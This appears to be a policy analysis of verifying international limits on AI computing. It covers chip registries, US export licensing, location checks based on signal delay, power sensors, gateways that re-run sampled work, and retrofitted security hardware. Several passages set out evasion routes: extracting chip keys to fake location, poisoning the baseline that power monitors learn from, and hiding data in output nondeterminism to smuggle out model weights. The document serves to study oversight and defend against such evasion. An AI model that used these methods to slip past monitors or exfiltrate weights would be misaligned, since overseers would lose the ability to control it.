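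Which plan is safer against hidden chips depends on how an AI would use computing to gain power. If it needs robots and factories, destroying the chip industry leaves it with few resources. If it can do great damage with software alone, a covert project would be more dangerous in a world where nobody else had advanced AI for defense.

The case for dismantling is clearer when it comes to replacement chips. The reader believed that most chips fail after about five years of use. Lighter use and spare parts would make them last longer, but a fourteen-year project would probably still have to replace many of them. If the factories were gone, the hidden stock could only shrink. Under Plan A, the project could steal new chips. In a year when the world stock grew from 200 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, a leak of 0.25% of the new chips would supply another 500,000. Auditors would therefore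 have to watch the factories and deliveries closely for as long as the deal lasted.

Like a shutdown, dismantling would avoid the need to check how chips are used. Inspectors would still have to find the chips, and a state that missed or withheld some would have a larger advantage over those that complied. Dismantling would also be harder politically. China would have to abandon its own extreme ultraviolet machine, a prototype of which Reuters reportedly found in a Shenzhen laboratory, and both countries would lose the benefits that Plan A promises from AI in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project sees those benefits as a large part of the plan's purpose, because it wants to use AI at the level of top human experts to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

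A participant who helped produce the scenario suggested a middle course, with heavy restrictions on chip supply and fewer on research. He guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. Compared with Plan A, auditors would have fewer new chips to track, but hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total, and faster progress in algorithms would make them more useful.

### Whether tracking chips means mass surveillance

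Several critics said that Plan A's chip rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's post on chip regulation, Alexander replies that the rules would cover chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them. All three would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

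Ordinary people don't own such chips. Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone, because training a frontier model on them would take more devices than anyone could assemble in secret.

Alexander compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and each sale is recorded in a database that doctors can consult. This is a nuisance for doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and the controls haven't turned the country into a police state. He argues that chip controls should be simpler because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He expects the controls to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. He also says that the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chip buyers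 in January 2026, and that critics of Plan A had hardly noticed.

Alexander concedes that the plan has drawbacks. The chip industry, which is now regulated about as strictly as the average US industry, would become one of the most strictly regulated. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer electronics approached twice its current level, governments might have to tax the chips in these devices until manufacturers redesigned the chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open-weight models but drop the requirement to publish algorithms, which is meant to stop a few companies from gaining too much power.

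His answer is convincing for chips that are easy to find, such as those in Google's data centres, which can be registered without searching homes. Intrusive methods become more useful as the search moves to smaller owners, which is why MIRI's later stages include undercover police work. Plan A can avoid much of this intrusion because it allows a small share of chips to go untracked.

But the plan relies on more than chip inspections to check that nobody is misusing that share. The AI Futures Project expects lie detectors to help rule out a covert project by 2040, which would mean questioning engineers and officials about secret work. That is considerably more intrusive than inspecting a factory, and Alexander's comparison with Xanax doesn't address this intrusion.

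## US rules for licensing data centres and checking where chips are

MIRI's draft and Plan A would both give governments powers over AI chips that no government yet has. The nearest existing system is American export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs to keep advanced chips away from China and other arms-embargoed countries. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. By early December Congress was close to requiring a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

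Enforcing export controls takes less information than enforcing a halt would. BIS only has to establish that a chip exported to Malaysia hasn't gone on to China. An authority enforcing a halt would want to know which building the chip is in, and would want to know the same about chips in the United States, which has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing capacity.

| Date | Requirement | Legal status in early December 2026 |
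|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence to send chips to data centres that rent heavily to Chinese companies | In force |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres of this kind need a licence to continue | In force |
| December 2027 | Exported AI chips need a security mechanism | Bill |
| December 2028 | The Commerce Department finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Bill |
| December 2030 | Last date for the department to require the stronger mechanisms, if it wants them | Bill |

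The last three dates assume that the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the deadlines that a House committee approved in March.

### A licence for renting out 750 H100s

BIS released its rule in mid-November and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close a gap in the existing controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting them in other countries.

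National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the main requirement. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold comes to

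12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or fewer than five racks of 72 chips, are enough to reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

The rule also applies after chips are delivered. For example, a data centre in Singapore that bought its chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents many of them to a Chinese company. Suppliers must warn buyers of this and keep records of how each data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

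Data centres that were already renting out this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not could face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This deadline could put nearly all the rented Chinese capacity that Epoch AI tracks on record with just three licence applications, one for each of the big sites in Johor. However, everything Chinese companies rent abroad comes to less than 3% of the world stock. Malaysia is also starting to collect its own records. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

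At the speed MIRI assumes, a customer just below the threshold, with 750 H100s, would take 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft. Matching the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3 would take 46 days. The threshold is reasonable for keeping Chinese companies away from the largest clusters, but if an authority used it to enforce a halt, customers below it could still carry out forbidden training runs.

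### Chips the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't cover most of the world's AI chips. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so Nvidia doesn't appear to need a licence to sell chips to Microsoft for a data centre in Iowa. Abroad, the new control applies only to data centres with large customers from embargoed countries. For other reasons, suppliers already needed a licence to send chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule adds five more, including Malaysia and Singapore.

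The data-centre control also leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately and chips too slow to count as advanced under American export law. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

The rule also gives the US government no record of the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls.

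The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law giving it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide, but it too wants Congress to authorise the rule.

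### Records of who bought what

The rule's reporting duty may be more useful than its licences for building a register. Suppliers can send chips to the five newly added countries without a licence if the user is an American company or its subsidiary, but they must report each sale to BIS. According to National Law Review, each report must give the companies involved and their parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month.

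These reports come close to the first level of monitoring, registration. But they don't have to include serial numbers, so BIS could not use them to trace an individual machine the way Gigabyte traced the rack in Shanghai. The duty also covers only new sales, and only some of those. Extending it to every sale in every country would be fairly simple, because chip makers and server makers already hold most of the information.

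The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a broader system. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how it divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allied countries could buy American chips without limit, and BIS would normally refuse sales to China and other embargoed countries. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. To enforce these allowances, BIS would have had to keep a running count for each country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

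*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends a central registry of chips that regulators could combine with location checks. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, contains a weaker version. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since inspectors would otherwise have to reconstruct years of exports from company files.

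### How signal delay shows where a chip is

A sales record shows where a chip went, while location verification is meant to show where it is now. Most proposals rely on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, a landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

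maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is at most 100 km away.

Suppose an importer claims that a chip is in Johor, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's answer after 2 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 200 km of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. In practice, answers take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays. These delays make the distance limit looser, but it still holds. Even if the chip in Johor took 15 milliseconds to answer, BIS would know that it wasn't in Shenzhen.

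An owner can delay a chip's response to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Deliberate delays would widen the range of possible locations to cover much of the world, which would itself look suspicious. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, so a careful authority would allow for 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time rather than 100.

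Each chip also signs its answers with a secret key stored inside it, so that the landmark can identify which chip is answering. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer for chips that had gone to Shenzhen. GPS would be a poor substitute for landmarks because its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. Supporters of the method see this imprecision as an advantage because the owner doesn't have to reveal the chip's exact address. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow the area, and for export control it is usually enough to know the country. During a halt, the method could show that a chip had not left its region, but inspectors would still have to check that it was in its declared building.

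### Servers, cost and the six-month estimate

IAPS estimates that a worldwide system for checking chip locations would need 100 to 500 new servers near the main data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, with the higher figure equal to the price of about 400 H100s.

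*Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only scheme for several years. A million dollars would pay for only ten such servers for four years, so the estimate is probably based on fewer landmarks, placed where smuggling is most likely, or on rented ones. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's cloud servers, which suggests renting is practical. Either way, the cost is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

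The time needed is less certain. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months, which assumes that the chips need only new firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supports that assumption because Nvidia's documents show that the chips already contain the necessary keys. Critics reply that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but such changes would be necessary only if the existing keys were not secure enough. The time needed therefore depends on who might try to defeat the system, and six months is plausible for one that catches ordinary smugglers.

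Google already monitors the location of its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. An authority would not have to wait for Google to build a tracking system from scratch, but it would still have to trust the results Google reports.

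### Nvidia's software covers about half a per cent of the world's capacity

In December 2025 Nvidia described a monitoring service that data centres could choose to install. Blackwell chips would get it first, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. By then it also supported the older Hopper generation and the new Vera Rubin.

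On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement does not cover universities, companies that run their own hardware, or large cloud companies such as Microsoft.

The software then covered just over 100,000 chips. If all of them were B200s, they would amount to about 225,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of a world stock of 45 million. Nvidia took about five months to go from announcement to general release, close to the IAPS estimate for deployment. But after six more months of voluntary use, nearly all the world's chips were still not covered. A government planning a quick rollout therefore has more reason to worry about getting owners to install the software than about writing it.

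According to Nvidia's technical description, the service uses a small program on each server to collect data about the chips and send it to Nvidia's cloud. The program can't change a chip's settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also offers attestation, a cryptographic check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Nvidia runs this check daily or on demand.

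The service doesn't offer attestation for Hopper chips, so Nvidia has to trust what the server reports, and a dishonest owner could presumably keep listing chips that had left the building. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI assumes that Hoppers made up 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024. It may be possible to close the gap, since the demonstration with Google's servers relied on H100s' ability to prove their identity.

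How the software establishes location is less clear. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or given details of how the location checks will work in audits. Nvidia also hasn't announced any penalties for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

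Some customers may install the software willingly if it helps them get a licence. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt it on those terms. He also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. Linking location checks to licences could therefore speed up installation among legitimate buyers, but they are the least likely to be hiding chips.

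### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version. His approval was the last that negotiators needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

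The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections of data centres or company statements about where their chips are, instead of requiring the chips to respond to signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If it chose company statements, the act would add little to a register based on owners' reports.

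The deadlines have become longer since 2025. The first version gave the department 180 days to require a basic mechanism, and the House committee's version gives it a year. The department would have two years, instead of one, to assess stronger mechanisms. It would then have up to two more years to require them, but would no longer have to do so. Rehman suspects that pressure from industry explains the changes and points out that the department could act sooner. Congress had not released the final text by early December, but Eastland reports that the negotiators made few changes to the bill.

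Even if it kept to schedule, the act would cover a small part of the world's chips at first. If the mechanism became compulsory in December 2027 and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the capacity in December 2028 would be less than a year old. In the first half of 2026, 22% of new capacity went to countries other than the United States. If that share stayed the same, the mechanism would cover about 13% of world capacity after its first year. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because the 22% includes chips made in China, although resales of older chips abroad would raise it slightly.

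Rehman also objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips or bring in substitutes. The alleged Supermicro conspirators set up their dummy servers for a visit they knew was coming, so inspections at random times would be much more useful. The bill allows these but does not require them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately responding, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. However, it now plans to require some of its customers to use location software,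 which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

The commercial objection is more serious. Townhall's columnist recalls that Congress tightened export rules for satellites in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. If buyers similarly abandoned Nvidia, the United States would lose its records of those buyers as well as the sales. A quick switch seems unlikely, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia.

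### Beijing's objections

China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contain backdoors, hidden functions that would let the United States bypass their security. Calls in Washington for location verification prompted the questions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia strongly denies any backdoors, and software experts say the company could build location verification without weakening its chips.

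The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the act, responds to similar fears in *The Chip Security Act* by quoting a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The act could let the US government learn that a chip had moved, but would not give it the means to switch the chip off.

This clause may not satisfy Beijing, because even a harmless location check would mean running an American company's software in Chinese data centres and reporting the results abroad. The two countries could ease the problem by agreeing to operate landmarks jointly and use software that both sides could examine. Nvidia has already published the source code of the program it installs on servers. Huawei would need a similar system for its chips, and American officials would have as much reason to distrust Huawei's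 secret keys as Chinese officials have to distrust Nvidia's.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can't respond to a landmark if it is switched off, broken, in storage or cut off from the internet. If 1% of a million tracked chips didn't respond on a given day, investigators would have 10,000 chips to ask about, most of them probably silent for innocent reasons. The House committee's text would give owners a reasonable time to repair a failed mechanism before they had to report it.

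If a halt switched chips off, landmarks would get no reply from either compliant or hidden chips, so a missing reply would not show which chips were hidden. Location verification is therefore useful before such a halt, when it can help authorities find the chips, and during a halt that leaves some chips running. While the chips are off, authorities have to rely on inspectors and seals.

Owners can also decline to install the software. Nvidia can refuse to supply or support customers who decline, and BIS can refuse them a licence, but neither has much influence over someone who bought smuggled chips in Shenzhen and never expected support from Nvidia. The software would therefore not locate most of the chips that are already missing.

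Even on chips that do respond, a government might defeat the method by extracting a chip's key and faking its location. The key is tiny and sits inside the processor, so extracting it takes highly specialised tools, but a state could have them. Tee and Happel, who share Scher and Thiergart's concern about this attack, propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each chip by its hardware characteristics, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but those tests can't show how it would perform on millions of chips or against a state trying to imitate a chip's characteristics.

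For a smuggler, extracting keys from thousands of chips may cost more than it earns. A state that wanted to hide 5,000 chips from a treaty partner could put far more effort into each one. The delay method is therefore better suited to domestic discovery and catching smugglers than to international verification.

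## Checking what located chips are used for

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre within days, but they can't tell by looking what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that forbidden computing leaves no such physical traces. A rack training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, and once the operator clears the memory, nothing on the chips records the job.

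Outsiders have to measure what the chips are doing while they run, or get the owner to prove afterwards what they did. But the owner wants to keep code, weights and customers' messages secret. Engineers have not finished most of the tools that would satisfy both sides, so an authority that had to act quickly would start by switching chips off.

### Confirming that chips are off

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an AI agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and only three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They treat a full shutdown as the last resort that still works when other checks leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

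| Method | What it shows | What it can miss | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Number of chips, unplugged cables, unbroken seals | Anything that happens between visits | Escorts for visitors, who see the layout and equipment |
| Cameras | Anyone opening, moving or reconnecting a server | Blind spots and faked footage | Pictures of staff and equipment |
| Power readings | Whether the chips are drawing electricity | A second power supply that bypasses the meter | Almost no secrets, once the chips are off |

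Power readings are much better at detecting secret chip use when all the chips are supposed to be off. Ten thousand H100s use about 12 megawatts, including servers and cooling. If the owner secretly ran 100 of them, they would use about 120 kilowatts, which would stand out in a building that should use almost nothing. In a working data centre of that size, it would be 1% of the load and easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

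Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors need footage that the owner can't fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes as ideal the cameras used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but they aren't commercially available. The best commercial camera it identifies has a security chip and digital certificates, though the camera's documentation doesn't confirm that it marks recordings with the time and place. In the first weeks, an authority would probably have to make up for weaker cameras with more inspectors.

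The owner's main cost comes from leaving the chips idle. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 and with a working life of five years, an H100 loses roughly $6,200 in value a year. For 10,000 chips, that is $62 million, and the owner also loses income from customers. The owner would save only about $8 million on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Seals and cameras can reveal a restart but can't prevent one. If a government expelled the inspectors and switched 10,000 H100s back on, the chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP training limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day. Inspectors could slow this down by removing the network cables and storing them elsewhere.

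### Capping the connections between chips

The quickest way to let some chips keep working may be to limit the connections between them. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer requests mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment but would not need to see any code.

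A rough calculation shows why this could work. In their worst-case traffic estimates, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume that a chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second and that each token takes up about 200 bytes when sent to a customer. A group of 128 chips would then need a link that carries

128 × 2,000 × 200 ≈ 51 million bytes per second.

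Training a model with 100 billion weights across several groups would require each group to share its adjustments to those weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 200 billion bytes, which would take over an hour to send through the same link. An ordinary training run makes this exchange at least about once a minute.

Distributed training methods that exchange less data would weaken the cap. A group of 128 chips is also large enough to break MIRI's proposed limits on its own. At the speed MIRI assumes, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in nine days. The cap is therefore much better at preventing training runs that need thousands of chips than at enforcing limits as low as MIRI's. Groups of 16 chips, the size of MIRI's threshold, would take much longer to reach these limits, but they may be too small to run the largest models efficiently.

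### Measuring the current each chip draws

A sensor on a single chip's power cable shows more about what the chip is doing than a meter for the whole building does, because the current rises and falls in different patterns for different kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo, the engineering firm that is also running the one-rack pilot of traffic copying. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a small language model or training it. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that any unfamiliar pattern would raise an alarm.

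The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. This included training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or lowering the chip's power limit. When the check ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

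Kimpson summarises a different approach that two other teams tested in 2026. Each team used labelled examples to build a program that recognises training. Gargiulo and Kulp's program was right 97% of the time and Rahman and Tajdari's 98%, but both did worse against some disguises that weren't in their examples. At worst, they detected 48% and 43% of the disguised training, respectively. Gargiulo and Kulp got back to at least 98% by adding a second test. A check based only on the permitted work should be harder to evade with a new disguise, because the cheat has to imitate that work closely.

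The false alarms would be a problem in a large data centre, where 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day at a rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours. Investigators could focus on alarms from many neighbouring chips at once, since a big training run would set off hundreds together. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear signs in stages, starting by asking for an explanation and going as far as temporarily shutting down the cluster.

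A dishonest owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work, which sets the alarm threshold. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recording stopped the check from detecting a hidden run that shared the chip with permitted work. No alarm revealed the fault. Testing the system with ordinary training didn't reveal it either, because the check still caught undisguised training.

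Kimpson used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model. He also assumed that the owner couldn't touch the sensor and wouldn't adjust the disguise to beat it. Seals and cameras could help protect the sensor. The second assumption is less safe, because a government could buy the same sensor and practise on its own chips for months.

### Re-running a sample of the work

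Sensors can show that a chip is doing something unexpected, but they don't show that an owner's account of the work is true. To check the account, inspectors can repeat part of the work and compare the results. For example, American inspectors might do this at a Chinese data centre that is allowed to answer chatbot requests but not to train models. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would collect the evidence for this check, but left the re-running to other researchers.

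1. Engineers install the gateway on every data link between the cluster and the outside world. Inspectors and cameras confirm that no other link leaves the building.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in the data and sends it out on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't hide messages in those fields or in the timing. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither side controls them.
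3. The gateway computes a hash of the data, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The Americans receive the hashes but can't work out the data from them.
4. An optical splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of every hash, to confirm that nothing else reaches the Americans. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the Americans pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a secure facility, where a computer checks that they produce the same hashes.
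6. The facility runs the declared model on the same requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn whether they match but don't see the model or the messages.

The inspectors need only a modest sample. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much data the centre handles. If only 0.01% are false, they need about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

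Matching answers don't prove that the cluster did nothing else. The operator could train a model in secret inside the building, and the gateway would only make it harder to get the results out. The same model can also give slightly different answers to the same request, so the facility has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that comes to

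200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a model of one terabyte in under three days. A few pages describing a better training method would take a fraction of a second. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software, according to Cankaya and colleagues. They also recommend further checks on traffic inside the cluster.

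The secure facility is difficult to build because both governments have to trust it. Baker and colleagues propose letting the inspecting side supply and operate the computers while the inspected side controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. To repeat the work exactly, the Americans would want the same Huawei chips that the data centre uses, but they might suspect those chips of containing hidden functions. Imitating the chips in software on trusted machines would be safer, but one expert estimates that it would be about 10,000 times as expensive, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

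### "Within a few years"

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, gives the most optimistic broad assessment. It concludes that states could probably check AI development and use in data centres "within a few years" if they worked on it seriously. One approach would combine special monitoring hardware in the data centres with a secure facility that both sides had verified. According to the report's summary, states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort, so "a few years" may mean as many as five.

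Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips they need. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. Their estimate could therefore be too cautious for an agreement that covers only commercial data centres. But the estimate also depends on a serious effort by governments that don't trust each other.

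Baker and colleagues give conditions but no date. They describe six kinds of checks, or "layers", each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement. Three are technical. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, which could start soonest. These can reveal how chips are used as well as where they are, because the engineers who set up a training run know what it is.

- Network taps copy data as it passes between chips or servers. The most thorough taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps further away are easier to add but see less of the traffic.
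- Sensors measure electricity use, heat or other physical signs. Inspectors can use them to estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it. Small margins of error might require a device for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.
- Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of the work. But existing features are probably too weak, and owners might have to replace millions of chips.

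Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until research and testing make substantial progress. They also expect the external devices to leave a noticeable margin of error even at their best. This error would matter more later in an agreement, as better algorithms made small amounts of computing more useful.

The two assessments are compatible but not fully independent. Miles Brundage, who works on AI verification, is an author of both, and Aaron Scher of MIRI also contributed to the Oxford report.

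### Fitting devices to existing chips

Retrofitting would avoid the wait for a new generation of chips. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device could destroy the AI chip.

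Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an estimate of around 18 months for convincing prototypes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests deployment in two to four years, through a firmware update or a retrofit, if the devices are easy to combine with modern chips and software. The estimates roughly agree if the longer one includes installation.

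Installation would be a big job but probably not the slowest part. Suppose the world's AI chips are in 2 million servers and a team of technicians can fit devices to four servers a day. Five thousand teams would finish in 100 working days. Manufacturing the devices and convincing both governments that they were safe would probably take longer. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple designs that both sides can inspect, physically scanning the devices to confirm that nobody has added anything, and completely dismantling some chosen at random.

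### Chips that govern themselves

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, describes two functions that companies could build into their chips. An operating licence is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews regularly, and the chip stops working without it. On-chip verification lets the user prove facts about the work, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing the code or data. A regulator could use a licence to stop a chip without knowing what it was doing, so only verification would let the regulator check how the chip is used.

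The quickest version would be a firmware update for existing chips. CNAS expected its mechanisms to take months to develop and deploy in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. An early licence could be useful on chips exported to countries where smuggling is common. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) comes from a team that had earlier proposed such a switch as the fastest option, but it warns that a sophisticated attacker could defeat that switch by physically attacking one weak point. The paper's newer design would build thousands of small security blocks into future chips. Each would check for permission separately, so an attacker would presumably have to defeat them all.

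Stronger protection would take longer. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years of work, and widespread use would take about four years more. At the recent growth rate, chips made after the change would make up 84% of capacity after two years and 97% after four. If a halt also stopped chip production, an authority would need retrofits or inspectors for the old chips.

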